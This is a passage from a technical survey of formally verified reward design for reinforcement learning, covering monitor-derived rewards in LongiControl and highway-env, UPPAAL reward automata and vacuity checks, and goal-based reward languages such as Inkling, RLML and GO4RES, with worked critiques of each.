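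Even the corrected scaling function can have less effect than its curve suggests. Suppose a car is 2 metres per second over the speed limit, far from the next limit, and accelerating at 1 metre per second squared. Scaling lowers the "cruising" margin from −2 to −8 but leaves the "too fast" margin at −1. The overall margin is the larger of the two, so it is −1 with or without scaling. No scaling function can penalise a car that holds a steady speed above the limit, because the car's margin is 0 and scaling must leave 0 unchanged.

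### The same sign but a different optimal policy

A scaling function preserves the verdict on each action, but the optimal policy also depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose the monitor requires the car to stay below the speed limit. A careful driver never exceeds the limit and has a goal reward of −0.3 per step. A fast driver always exceeds it by 0.5 metres per second and has a goal reward of −0.1.

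| Safety term | Careful driver | Fast driver | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin in m/s | −0.3 | −0.6 | Careful |
| Cubed margin in m/s | −0.3 | −0.225 | Fast |
| Cubed margin in km/h | −0.3 | −5.93 | Careful |

The sign is the same in every row, but the "strong penalty" in metres per second makes speeding optimal.

To prevent this, Qian and Mitsch recommend an offset: when the goal reward is never positive and has minimum δ, each violation should incur an extra penalty of |δ|, so that a violating step always scores worse than a safe one. Their experiments use an offset of 1. LongiControl's printed formula for jerk allows much larger penalties, since switching from full acceleration to full braking in one step would incur a penalty of 60.

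Even if δ were −1, the offset would make each violating step worse than each safe step, but a run with a violation could still have a higher return than a safe run. With the offset, a violation of 0.1 incurs a single penalty of 1.1. If it improves the goal reward by 0.2 in each of the next ten steps, the gain is worth about 1.89 at γ = 0.99, which exceeds the penalty.

### The potential-based version

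Qian and Mitsch also propose a version that uses potential-based shaping. The potential of a state is the margin of the action that led to it. At each step, the agent receives the new action's margin minus the previous action's.

The theorem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* assumes a potential that depends only on the state, but here it also depends on the previous action. This is mostly harmless, because LongiControl includes the previous acceleration in the agent's state, and the additions would cancel along a run in any case. The potential at the end of a run is not zero, but that hardly matters for long runs. After a minute of driving, or 600 steps, its weight is about 0.002.

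The choice of γ = 1 matters more, because Qian and Mitsch take their learner's settings from LongiControl, whose discount factor is 0.99. As with the cleaning robot's penalty for making messes, the mismatch leaves a remainder at every step, here 0.01 times the new potential. The agent in effect receives 1% of its margin, so a margin of −4 lowers the reward by only 0.04.

Setting γ correctly would remove even that. If the margin replaces the speeding penalty, as Qian and Mitsch describe, the original reward contains no penalty for speeding, and proper shaping cannot add one. Without such a penalty, an agent that Dohmen and colleagues rewarded only for staying close to the speed limit broke it, because driving 5 km/h too fast earned the same reward as driving 5 km/h too slow. The original reward therefore has to include the requirement to stay within the limit.

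### The LongiControl experiments

The test route has limits of 50 km/h for the first 250 metres, 80 up to 500 metres, 40 up to 750 metres and 50 after that. Qian and Mitsch connected the simulator to the monitor in two ways:

- **Configuration 1** uses the next limit as d, so the car must slow down before a lower limit begins.
- **Configuration 2** uses the current limit as d, so the car only has to meet each limit by the end of its stretch.

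For a car at 80 km/h approaching the 40 km/h stretch, S is about 66 metres in the first configuration and 4.5 metres in the second. Full braking over 4.5 metres would slow it only to about 78 km/h. Qian and Mitsch chose this unusual requirement to test whether the monitor could change what the agent learned.

They trained several agents with soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for continuous actions. Episodes continued after a violation.

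| Reward | Configuration | Learning rate | Epochs to convergence | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LongiControl reward | None | 0.0001 | 3,000 | None described |
| Margin with offset | 1 | 0.00001 | 1,250 | Some agents, when the next limit was lower |
| Margin with offset | 2 | 0.00001 | 1,750 | None |
| Component-wise scaling | 2 | 0.00001 | 3,000 | On entering the 40 km/h stretch |
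| Potential-based | 2 | 0.00001 | 2,250 | None |

"None" in the last column means that the agents satisfied the monitor. In Configuration 2, a car can satisfy the monitor and still enter the 40 km/h stretch much too fast, so the result does not show that these agents obeyed the posted limits. The paper describes the remaining violations in words, without counts.

The agents with margin-based rewards generally stayed further below the limit than the baseline agent, which scored highest on the standard reward. With component-wise scaling, the agent tended to reach 80 km/h near the end of that stretch and entered the next one too fast. This is good evidence that the designer can influence driving behaviour by adjusting the monitor, though here the adjustment also produced a violation.

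Qian and Mitsch conclude that some of the new rewards led to faster convergence. The evidence is weak because the baseline's learning rate was ten times as high as the others', and each reward has its own scale and its own optimum. A lower learning rate often slows training, which would make the new rewards look worse than they are, but it can also flatten a learning curve before the policy has stopped improving. The comparison should test every reward at a range of learning rates.

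### Why the policy does not inherit the proof

The introduction to the paper describes the generated reward function as inheriting the model's safety guarantees. This is true of the verdicts, since a negative margin always identifies a choice that the verified controller would not make. It is not true of a policy trained on the reward, for which three further conditions would have to hold:

1. The policy makes a permitted choice in every state that the proof covers.
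2. The vehicle and its surroundings behave as the model describes.
3. The run starts in a state from which the model can stay safe.

Training does not guarantee the first condition, because the optimal policy may sometimes violate it for a better goal reward, and a trained policy may not be optimal. Qian and Mitsch suggest adding a shield, which is software that blocks forbidden actions at runtime.

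*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) gives a method for proving the condition after training. For the robot in the corridor, a tool would have to show that whenever p > 0, the network's velocity v satisfies p + Tv > 0. Such a proof would cover every possible distance, including those that never came up in training. The network's choices would then always fit the verified program, so the proof about the program would apply to the network too.

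The second condition may fail even in LongiControl. The monitor assumes that the car can always brake at 3 metres per second squared, but in the simulator the strongest braking depends on the car's speed. If the car could brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared at some speeds, slowing from 20 to 11.1 metres per second would take about 55 metres, so a car that started braking 50 metres before the new stretch would enter it too fast.

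The proof also cannot show whether the designer has connected the model to the right quantities. The theorem holds for any limit d at any position e, so both configurations use the same verified model, even though one lets a car enter a 40 km/h stretch at nearly twice the limit.

### Scaling functions as part of the model

Designers currently write scaling functions in separate code, where a sign error or a mismatched unit could go unnoticed. Qian and Mitsch propose letting designers write these functions into the hybrid program as annotations, but leave open what the prover should then check.

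At a minimum, the designer would have to show that the two conditions in the definition hold. This is easy for the cube, because r × r³ = r⁴ is positive whenever r is not 0. Automatic procedures for real arithmetic can also handle cube roots if y = r^(1/3) is rewritten as y³ = r. These procedures don't fully cover exponentials, so the designer would have to give a separate argument that the exponential in the distance preference is always positive.

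These checks would still accept the cubed penalty that makes speeding optimal. A more useful annotation would state the units of each term and require that a larger violation never receives a smaller penalty. A stronger one would require that a violation never improves the agent's return. If the goal reward always lies between δ and 0, an agent that never violates the monitor again has a return of at least δ/(1 − γ). Penalizing every violation by more than |δ|/(1 − γ) would therefore meet this requirement, provided that a permitted action always exists. In the train model one does, since full braking is always permitted. With δ = −1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty would have to exceed 100, compared with an offset of 1 in the experiments. Such a large penalty might make learning unstable, so a shield may be more practical.

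### A framework for proof and training

*Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* (Mitsch, 2024) sketches a process that includes reward shaping. The designer starts with a partial model, and other tools help fill in when each action is safe. A theorem prover checks the completed model, and ModelPlex turns it into a monitor. The monitor's margins then shape the reward, so that the trained network seldom needs correcting. Finally, a verification tool either proves that the network always satisfies the monitor or finds regions where it does not. The designer can use these regions for retraining or cover them with a shield.

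In this process, a penalty that is too weak means the network needs more correction, but it does not make the final system unsafe as long as the shield works and the model fits reality. Using these rewards this way seems better than relying on them for safety.

The train's monitor is cautious, so a negative margin means only that the proof does not cover the action. At 49 metres from the lower limit, braking at 2.9 has a margin of −0.1, but a train that kept braking at that rate would slow to 11.1 metres per second after 47.7 metres, before the lower limit begins. Mitsch says that an action with a negative margin will inevitably lead to a safety violation unless a safe fallback replaces it, which is too strong for the train.

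An open problem in the framework is how to derive a reward for reaching a goal. A safety proof doesn't provide one, so the designer still has to write it by hand. dL can also express liveness properties, such as that a car will get through a junction. Proofs of these properties often use a quantity that measures progress, and Mitsch suggests rewarding the agent for making progress faster than the proof requires.

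The cost of producing verified models is falling. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had a language model write proofs for KeYmaera X and revise them after each failure. The language model proved all five case studies, none of which the prover's own automation could solve. One of them, about cooling a nuclear power plant, had taken a human expert three days. Each success took no more than eight runs and $24 of model calls. KeYmaera X checks every proof, so a mistake by the language model cannot produce a false theorem, but the designer still has to make sure the theorem describes the right system.

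### The highway study

Prebet and colleagues tested how well a verified model matched highway-env, the simulator in a public case study on motorway driving that also included a written specification. They proved that a car on a single lane whose controller obeys their monitor never collides with the car in front, however long the trip lasts and even if its braking power and reaction time vary within set bounds. They then trained networks with the simulator's own reward and checked them against the monitor.

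The simulator differed from the specification and the model in several ways:

| Specification or model | Simulator |
|---|---|
| "Brake" always slows a moving car | By default, "brake" lowers a target speed, so a car at 10 with a target of 20 speeds up to 15 |
| Braking power may be less than the maximum | The car always brakes with full power |
| The car in front may brake hard at any time | The car in front rarely brakes hard |
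| Cars move continuously | The simulator calculates positions in short steps |

The first difference would have undermined any reward based on the monitor, because the monitor would have approved "brake" as safe at moments when that action made the car go faster. Prebet and colleagues avoided this by changing the simulator's settings so that the network controlled the acceleration directly.

Their first network had learned to drive among cars that rarely braked hard. When the car in front made an emergency stop and the network's car had only its weakest permitted braking, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. With either a runtime monitor or a shield, it never crashed, and its average reward rose from about 5.4 to 16.5.

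The second network was trained with frequent emergency stops, and most training runs started in states where a crash was avoidable. The task was also simplified by assuming full braking power. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with emergency stops. The verification tool still found 11,059 regions in which the network could make a forbidden choice. Simulations started from examples in these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops. These counts are not accident rates, because the tool deliberately searches for failures, but they show that 1,000 runs without a crash can reveal little about rare situations.

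In 181 of the simulations in ordinary traffic and 40 of those with emergency stops, the car crashed even if it braked fully from the start, although the proof rules out such crashes. The cause was the simulator's coarse time step. With a finer step, these crashes disappeared, while almost all of the crashes caused by the network's actions remained. Before training on a reward from a verified model, designers can likewise run the model's safe fallback in the simulator. If the fallback ever fails from a state that the proof covers, the model and the simulator disagree, and the reward may train the agent for a vehicle that behaves differently from the simulated one.

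## Reward functions checked as timed automata: UPPAAL

Qian and Mitsch verify a model of a vehicle and derive a reward from it. A designer can also verify the reward function itself by writing it as a small state machine and checking statements such as "the reward is negative whenever the car is off the road". Researchers have done this with UPPAAL, a model checker for real-time systems from Uppsala University and Aalborg University.

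### Timed automata

A timed automaton is a finite-state machine with resettable clocks, as Behrmann, David and Larsen (2005) explain in *A Tutorial on Uppaal*. The clocks hold real numbers and all advance at the same rate. Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 if it delivers a parcel within 8 seconds of picking it up, and 4 if it takes longer. An automaton R with one clock, y, can express this:

| From | To | Signal | Guard | Update |
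|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking | Carrying | `parcel?` | None | y := 0 |
| Carrying | Paid | `depot?` | y ≤ 8 | reward := 10 |
| Carrying | Paid | `depot?` | y > 8 | reward := 4 |
| Paid | Looking | None | None | reward := 0 |

The question mark means R waits for a signal from another automaton, which sends it as `parcel!` or `depot!`. Here the other automaton stands for the environment and can send either signal at any time.

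A guard allows a move but does not force it. To force one, the designer gives a location an invariant, a condition that must hold while the automaton stays there. "Paid" is a committed location, which the automaton must leave before any time passes.

The clock can take infinitely many values, so UPPAAL works with finitely many sets of values, called zones, each defined by constraints such as y ≤ 8.

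### Properties of reward values

UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries* defines the two queries that matter most here. `A[] p` is true if p holds in every reachable state, and `E<> p` is true if p holds in at least one. The robot's designer could check that late deliveries never earn the full reward:

```
A[] ((R.Paid and y > 8) imply reward < 10)
```

This property holds. If it failed, UPPAAL could produce a trace leading to the violation. The designer can also ask for the lowest reward in a set of states, using the syntax in UPPAAL's *Syntax of Symbolic Queries*. For example, `inf{R.Paid}: reward` returns 4.

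UPPAAL evaluates properties only after each complete move. If a single move set the reward to 10 and then back to 0, no query would detect the 10, so the automaton needs the location "Paid".

A property of this kind constrains the reward at each step, but the agent maximises the sum of rewards. In the table of changes to the delivery robot's original reward, all five versions give a negative reward for entering the wet corridor, so they would all pass `A[] (wet imply reward < 0)`, but only two make the dry route optimal.

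### The four steps of MoVEMo

Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues (2018) built a complete process around such checks in *MoVEMo*:

1. The designer draws one automaton for each goal, such as staying in the middle of the road. Each location describes a situation and has its own reward formula.
2. The designer writes properties about the rewards, and UPPAAL checks them against every input that a model of the environment can produce. If a property fails, the designer studies the counterexample and corrects the automata.
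3. Software translates the automata into a runtime monitor for LARVA, a tool that generates monitors in Java.
4. During training, the monitor follows the agent through the locations of every automaton, combines their rewards into one number and sends it to the agent.

Unlike the RML monitors described earlier, whose verdicts the designer turns into rewards, this monitor calculates the rewards itself. The translation is mostly direct:

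| UPPAAL model | LARVA monitor |
|---|---|
| Channel for signals | Listener for events in the simulator |
| Guard | The same guard |
| Update | The same update, which can also send a reward to the agent |
| Clock | Timer |

Mallozzi and colleagues describe the translation as preserving behaviour but do not prove it, and their introductory example suggests why a proof would help. A reward automaton gives 1 if a signal x is at most 20 and −1 otherwise. The environment's automaton emits an event and assigns the new value of x in the same transition. Mallozzi and colleagues consider it easy to see that the reward is negative whenever x is above 20.

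Under UPPAAL's rules, this appears to be false. UPPAAL tests the guards on both sides of a signal before making any update, so the reward automaton tests the old value of x. If x changes from 0 to 25, the reward is 1. UPPAAL would find this counterexample, and the designer could fix the model by updating x one move earlier. A LARVA monitor with the same guard would presumably read the new value and give −1, so its reward would differ from the model's.

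### The racing study

The team tested MoVEMo in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with an agent that controlled the steering, accelerator and brake. The automata rewarded the agent for staying in the middle of the road and for holding 100 km/h on straight stretches and a lower speed on bends. They penalised damage, getting stuck and driving close to other cars.

The verified model had six automata with 21 states, but the goals as described need eight automata, including four for cars ahead, behind, left and right. The listed input signals are track position, speed, angle and damage, but not the sensors for other cars, so the check may not have covered every automaton used in the races.

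The comparison used a benchmark reward from an existing TORCS project. The figures are averages over 100 trials, each of which lasted until the agent had learned to drive and completed 20 laps:

| | Benchmark, no opponents | MoVEMo, no opponents | Benchmark, opponents | MoVEMo, opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 3.4 | 2.1 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| Episodes | 302.8 | 146.2 | 1,312.7 | 925.7 |
| Time in the centre of the road | 60.9% | 83.6% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
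| Time stuck | 5.3% | 4.6% | 29.7% | 37.2% |

Without opponents, the MoVEMo agent needed 38% less time than the benchmark agent and about half as many episodes. With opponents, it needed only 8% less time and got stuck more often, although one of its automata was designed specifically to penalise getting stuck.

These results do not isolate the effect of verification, because the two rewards ask for different driving. For a car with speed V at an angle θ to the track, the benchmark is

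V cos θ − V sin θ − V × |distance from the centre|

The formula has no target speed, so a car travelling at 200 km/h at a distance of 0.5 from the centre earns as much as a centred car at 100 km/h. An agent that aims for a steady 100 km/h and slows down for bends probably learns to complete 20 laps more easily. The formula also lacks an absolute value around sin θ. As printed, it would give a centred car pointing 45 degrees to one side 1.41V, more than the V it would give for driving straight. This may be a misprint, but if the code had the same error, the benchmark agent would have been at a disadvantage.

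A better test would be to train agents on both the uncorrected MoVEMo reward and the version corrected after the UPPAAL checks. Mallozzi and colleagues report that the checks helped them fix mistakes, but do not say what the mistakes were or how they affected training.

### A property that passes for the wrong reason

The paper prints two of the properties the team verified. One concerns the speed reward, which should be negative when the car's speed differs from the target by more than 10 km/h. The formula's condition is `goalSpeedStraight - speedX > 10`, which covers only cars that are slower than the target. At 130 km/h, the difference is −30, so the condition is false and the property doesn't constrain the reward.

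The other property is about the combined reward. It should be positive when an undamaged car is in the centre of a straight road and within 10 km/h of the target speed. The printed condition requires a speed error below 10, but it also repeats the requirement that the car be more than 10 km/h too slow. If the speed error is the distance from the target, no speed meets both:

| Speed (km/h) | Speed error | Error below 10? | Shortfall above 10? |
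|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 15 | No | Yes |
| 95 | 5 | Yes | No |
| 100 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 115 | 15 | No | No |

An "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. This property's condition is false in every state, so the property is vacuously true and would pass even if perfect driving earned a reward of −1,000.

If the speed error instead means the car's speed minus the target, a car at 85 km/h has an error of −15 and meets both conditions. The check is then no longer vacuous, but it requires a positive reward for cars that are too slow and does not cover a car at 95 km/h. Neither reading matches the requirement as stated in words.

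### Testing for vacuity

A reachability query can reveal the problem by testing the condition alone:

```
E<> (TrackPos.centerRoad and Speed.goingStraight and Damage.no
     and speederror < 10 and goalSpeedStraight - speedX > 10)
```

If the result is false, the property is vacuous. The designer can then remove one part of the condition at a time to find the conflict. Here, removing either speed requirement should make the query true. Once the condition is reachable, UPPAAL can produce a trace to a state that satisfies it, and an `inf` query can return the lowest combined reward among those states.

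Behrmann and colleagues recommend reachability queries as sanity checks while designing any model. For a communication protocol, one such check is whether the sender can send a message at all.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the study of vacuity to work by Beer and colleagues in 2001, and notes that commercial model checkers now routinely test for it. Kupferman and Vardi explain in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* that the test is needed partly because most model checkers give a counterexample when a property fails but no evidence when it passes. A designer therefore has little reason to look again at a success.

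*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) describes the usual automatic test, which replaces part of a formula with "true" or "false" and runs the check again. For a reward property, the software can replace the conclusion with "false". If the property still passes, its condition never occurs.

The environment model can also make a sensible formula vacuous. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* gives the example of the property that every request eventually receives an acknowledgement, which is true of any system without requests. Similarly, adding the invariant y ≤ 8 to "Carrying" in the delivery robot's automaton would remove late deliveries from the model, so the property about them would pass even if the automaton gave a reward of 10 for each one.

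### Between the grid points

MoVEMo's environment model gives each signal a lower bound, an upper bound and a step size. UPPAAL then checks every combination of the resulting values, but the LARVA monitor receives exact values from the simulator, which can fall between the steps.

Suppose the speed reward is 12 minus the shortfall from 100 km/h, and the property to check is that any shortfall above 10 earns a negative reward. If the model uses speeds in steps of 5, the smallest such shortfall is 15, which earns −3, so the property passes. During training, however, a car at 88.5 km/h has a shortfall of 11.5 and earns +0.5. A step of 1 would reveal the error, but smaller steps add combinations to check. Four signals have about 2.8 million combinations with 41 values each, and about 43 million with 81 values each.

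Rounding time can cause similar errors. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to reward machines and gives an example in which an agent that waits 0.1 time units before acting earns about 11.1. If the agent can wait only for whole units, no policy has a positive return. UPPAAL's real-valued clocks avoid this error, but a model that updates its signals only at fixed intervals can still miss events between updates.

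The results also depend on the environment the model assumes. If the signals can take any combination of values within their ranges, an `A[]` result covers every driving situation on the grid. But the vacuity test becomes less informative, because a condition that is reachable in the model may be impossible in the simulator. If the designer restricts the signals to plausible combinations, the vacuity test becomes more informative, but the main check no longer covers situations the designer considered impossible.

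### Checking the model before training

Later work on autonomous driving models the car and its surroundings in more detail. *CommonUppRoad* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) converts traffic scenarios into timed games, which are timed automata that separate the car's actions from the environment's. UPPAAL can search such a game for a strategy that keeps the car safe, and it also has a built-in reinforcement learning engine.

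Gu (2024), in *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, extends this tool and recommends answering four questions before training:

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| How likely is the controller's information to differ too much from the true state? | Statistical model checking |
| Can the car follow any path without a collision or leaving the road? | `E[]`, which searches for a path where a condition always holds |
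| Can it also reach its destination? | `E<>` |
| Can it stay safe whatever the environment does? | Search for a safe strategy |

Training is pointless if the car has no safe path. In Gu's test scenario, a left turn at an intersection, the two path queries took less than 3 seconds in total.

The printed query for the destination is weaker than its description. It checks whether the car can reach a state where it is at the goal and not colliding, but an `E<>` query does not restrict earlier states. A run in which the car had already hit something could therefore satisfy it, unless the model ends the run at a collision or keeps a permanent record of it.

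Statistical model checking estimates probabilities from random simulations instead of searching all states. It can therefore handle decimal numbers and complicated equations of motion, whereas UPPAAL's exhaustive queries are more limited, according to its documentation. For exhaustive queries, Gu stores decimals as scaled integers, so with four decimal places 2.12 becomes 21,200.

Both rounding and slow sensing can hide danger. If two cars need 0.4 seconds to pass through each other's collision range, a controller that reads its sensors once per second may never register the collision. Gu first computed a shield by exhaustive search and then simulated the shielded car 100 times in each of three settings:

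| Decimal places | Time between sensor readings | Did the car come unsafely close? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | Not in 100 simulations |

Gu concludes that the first two settings are inadequate. However, the shield's query forbids only collisions and leaving the road, and the "unsafe" distance is three times the collision distance, so a car can come unsafely close without violating the query. In the last setting, all 100 simulations succeeded, but at the usual 95% confidence level this is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

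All these results depend on the assumption that the moving obstacle follows a fixed trajectory. A real driver might brake or swerve in response to the car, and neither the shield nor the simulations cover those reactions.

### Reward automata

Gu also models the reward as an automaton, with running totals for safety, comfort and progress. Safety has the highest priority and comfort the lowest. The automaton's location determines how fast each total changes:

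| Location | Situation | Safety | Comfort | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Normal driving | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| S2 | Harsh acceleration or turning | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| S3 | Moving away from the goal | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| S4 | Too close to an obstacle | −1 | 0 | 0 |

In the diagram, a collision also subtracts 100 from the safety total. The text instead describes dividing the total by a large number such as 100, which would raise any negative total (−50 would become −0.5).

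Three queries check that the automaton enters the right location in each situation. A fourth checks that the weighted sum of the totals is never positive in S4, so that other rewards cannot compensate for danger. The fourth query goes further than MoVEMo's printed properties because it concerns accumulated rewards. Gu reports that the queries exposed badly chosen weights, such as ones that let the accumulated rewards for progress exceed the punishment for unsafe situations. Gu also describes an agent that learns to crash when a permanent obstacle blocks the road, because the penalties for waiting add up to more than the penalty for a collision. The fourth query would not detect this problem, because penalties for waiting only lower the sum and so cannot make it positive.

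With the rates in the table, though, the fourth query should fail. After ten time units of normal driving, each total is 10, so with equal weights the car enters S4 with a sum of 30. Without a collision, it could stay there for almost 30 more time units before the sum reached zero. Gu writes that stopping the other rewards in S4 prevents them from exceeding the penalty, but this only stops them from growing. If a shield kept the car out of S4, the query would pass vacuously.

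### The effect on learning

Gu compared the automaton with an ordinary reward function, with and without a shield:

| Reward | Shield | Time to compute the shield | Training time | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton | Yes | 34.8 s | 15.1 s | 20 |
| Function | Yes | 34.8 s | 16.0 s | 20 |
| Automaton | No | None | 15.1 s | 20 |
| Function | No | None | 310.8 s | 500 |

The automaton reduced training time by about 95% without a shield, but when a shield was used, the form of the reward made almost no difference. Gu attributes these results to the shield narrowing the search and the automaton guiding exploration better than the function does.

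As in the racing study, the two rewards also differ in content. The function gives 10 for being safe, 5 for moving towards the goal, 1 for comfort, and an extra 100 for progress that reaches the goal. It never gives a negative reward, but the automaton's safety total falls whenever the car is too close to an obstacle. The function also breaks the intended priorities at the goal, because an unsafe arrival can earn 106, while a safe step elsewhere earns at most 16.

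Gu chose the function's weights after studying the automaton and running the queries, and the queries took less than 20 seconds. Choosing weights this way may be the method's most practical benefit, but the experiment does not measure how much design time it saved. The results cover one scenario, and the paper reports no repeated runs. It also lists queries for checking whether the strategies trained without a shield are safe and reach the goal, but does not give the results of those queries, so the faster training may not have produced an equally good driver.

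## Reward design tools for engineers: Inkling, RLML and goal models

People who know how a factory or chemical plant should run are rarely trained in logic. Some tools therefore let them state goals in something close to English, fill in a table, or draw a tree of requirements. Others use a language model to write the logical formula.

### Goals in Inkling

Inkling was the programming language of Bonsai, a Microsoft platform for training industrial controllers, which the company shut down in 2023. Zhao and Campos (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks*, describe how it let engineers write goals instead of reward functions. One of their test tasks used a robot that tilts a plate to keep a ball near the centre. With distances in metres, an engineer could write:

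```
avoid FallOff: distance in Goal.RangeAbove(0.1125)
drive Centre:  distance in Goal.RangeBelow(0.005)
```

Software translates each goal into an extended version of TLTL, the temporal logic for finite runs of any length:

| Goal | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| `reach` | Get into a range as quickly as possible | Eventually in range |
| `drive` | Get into a range quickly and stay there as much as possible | Always eventually in range |
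| `avoid` | Keep out of a range | Always not in range |
| `minimize`, `maximize` | Push a value as low or as high as possible | Always eventually past a stated bound |

The extension adds the "always" operator used here, which covers a set number of steps, usually those left in the episode. On the last step, "eventually" can refer only to that step, so the formula for `drive` holds exactly when the run ends in range. A ball that rolled around the edge for 99 steps and reached the centre on the 100th would satisfy the formula, so only the reward encourages the agent to stay in range.

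### From goals to a reward

The software builds an automaton from the formula and uses it to calculate a reward at every step. Until the automaton accepts, the reward is the robustness of the condition for moving on, such as minus the distance to the target. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign, so it would reward moving away.) A `reach` goal ends the episode on success. With the other goals, the episode continues and the reward becomes the robustness of the condition for staying in the accepting state. A `minimize` goal therefore gives a larger reward the further the value falls below its bound.

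Zhao and Campos found that this worked well only with some adjustments:

- The software divides each robustness value by the range of the variable, which it estimates from samples.
- It limits the reward for each step to between −2 and 2.
- If an episode of at most T steps ends early at step t, the agent receives 2(T − t) for success or −2(T − t) for failure.

The last rule stops an agent from failing on purpose to escape further penalties, because an agent that continues could not lose more than 2 per step. However, the penalty shrinks as the episode goes on. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and no discounting. A careful policy that earns 1 per step totals 100. A reckless policy that earns 1.2 per step and drops the ball after 98 steps totals 117.6 − 4 = 113.6, so the optimal policy breaks the `avoid` goal.

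When goals are joined with "and", their combined robustness is the smallest of the individual values. Zhao and Campos acknowledge that this hides progress on every other goal. The goal statements have no weights, so an engineer cannot mark one goal as more important than another.

### Results on industrial tasks

The trained agents balanced the ball within 5 millimetres of the centre, filled a tank to a chosen level, and controlled a chemical reactor without overheating it. In another test, a `minimize` goal required the ball's distance from the centre to fall below 11.25 millimetres. The satisfaction rate reached 100% after 90,000 steps, and the distance kept falling. These results are good evidence that the rewards can train useful controllers. But Zhao and Campos did not compare them with hand-written rewards, so the experiments do not show whether the goals give better results or only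 save effort.

The satisfaction rate can also overstate how well a policy performs. For a `drive` goal, it is 1 minus the product of the fraction of steps out of range and the scaled distance from the target. A controller that is out of range half the time, at a scaled distance of 0.1, scores 95%. Bonsai also reported the percentage of steps in range, which would be 50% for this controller.

### RLML: rewards in a table

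*Towards a Domain-Specific Modelling Environment for Reinforcement Learning* (Sinani, Salma and colleagues, 2025) presents RLML, a modelling language for people with little experience of reinforcement learning. An RLML model contains an environment, a learning algorithm with its settings, and a place for the results. The editor generates about 300 lines of Python or 1,500 lines of Java from the model.

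The environment consists of four lists. The 2024 preprint gives this example, with the labels simplified here:

```
states:   [A, B, C, D, E, F]
actions:  [[1,3], [0,2,4], [2], [0,4], [1,3,5], [2,4]]
rewards:  [[0,0,0,0,0,0], [0,0,100,0,0,0], [0,0,0,0,0,0],
           [0,0,0,0,0,0], [0,0,0,0,0,0], [0,0,100,0,0,0]]
terminal: [C]
```

States are numbered from 0, so the agent can move from A to B or D. Each row of rewards belongs to a starting state and each column to a destination. The agent earns 100 for entering C from B or F.

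This format can express any reward that depends only on the current and next states. A task that needs memory requires a separate state for each combination of position and history. The format has no formulas, so the table grows with the square of the number of states. The team's blackjack model has about 460 states, so it needs about 211,600 rewards. The team used a language model to generate such input files.

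The editor checks that each list is correctly formatted, that there is one list of actions per state, that the reward table is square and the right size, and that every terminal state is in the list of states. The documented checks do not cover whether an action's number refers to an existing state, or whether the rewards describe the intended task. If the user types B's reward of 100 in the first column instead of the third, the model passes every check, but the agent earns 100 each time it moves from B to A. Starting from B with γ = 0.9, moving back and forth between A and B gives a return of about 526, while reaching the goal through E and F gives 81.

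The format also has no probabilities, which Sinani and colleagues plan to add. In their blackjack model, the agent draws a card by moving to another state. Since an action is the number of the next state, the agent appears to choose which card it draws. Three algorithms found the shortest path in the six-state example. The paper reports no trials with non-technical users, for whom the team designed the language.

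### A goal model for a parking rover

Requirements engineers often break a broad goal into smaller ones until they can measure each one. *GO4RES* (Chan, Zilberman and Cheng, 2026) uses the resulting tree of goals to generate a reward function. Its example is a rover that learns to park.

The goal "park autonomously" has four subgoals. One is "avoid collisions", with a weight of 3 out of a total of 5.5. It divides equally into keeping a distance from objects and not hitting them. For the second part, the designer chooses a utility function, here the pressure on the bumper, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The software multiplies the weights along the branch, which gives the term

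(3/5.5) × (1/2) × pressure, or about 0.27 × pressure

The whole reward is a cost for the rover to minimise:

| Requirement | Measurement | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Align with the markings | Camera angle | 0.09 |
| Stop in the centre of the space | GPS distance | 0.09 |
| Keep away from objects | Lidar and radar | 0.27 |
| Do not hit anything | Bumper pressure | 0.27 |
| Finish quickly | Elapsed time | 0.18 |
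| Choose a space with room around it | Number of vehicles nearby | 0.09 |

The tree makes it easy to trace each term to a requirement, but it does not prevent mistakes. The penalty for being close to objects is the smaller of 0.3 × (1 − lidar distance) and 1 − radar distance. The factor of 0.3 is meant to express low trust in the lidar, for example in fog. Suppose the radar detects an object at a scaled distance of 0.1, while the lidar detects nothing and reports 1. The radar value is then 0.9 and the lidar value is 0, so the rover receives no penalty for being close to the object. Taking the larger value would give a penalty of 0.9.

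The evaluation is only a proof of concept. Besides the rover, Chan and colleagues reproduced an existing formula for designing a spacecraft antenna as a goal tree. They report no trained policies and leave the language's formal semantics to a later paper.

In *Model-Driven Design and Generation of Training Simulators for Reinforcement Learning*, Liaskos, Khan and colleagues (2024) add numbers to a similar diagram in a different way. The diagram's links run from the effects of actions to qualities such as a manufacturer's reputation. Delivering materials on time adds 1 to reputation and a badly made product subtracts 1, so an order with both leaves reputation unchanged. The diagram also describes the possible outcomes of each action and their probabilities, so software can turn it into a training simulator.

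### Weights, units and priorities

A weight means little without the scale of the quantity it multiplies. Suppose the delivery robot can drive fast, taking 40 seconds and using 9 watt-hours, or slowly, taking 60 seconds and using 4 watt-hours. Time and energy have equal weights, and the robot minimises their sum:

| Treatment of the two terms | Fast | Slow | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the raw numbers | 49 | 64 | Fast |
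| Divide by ranges of 200 seconds and 10 watt-hours | 1.10 | 0.70 | Slow |
| Divide by ranges of 30 seconds and 10 watt-hours | 2.23 | 2.40 | Fast |

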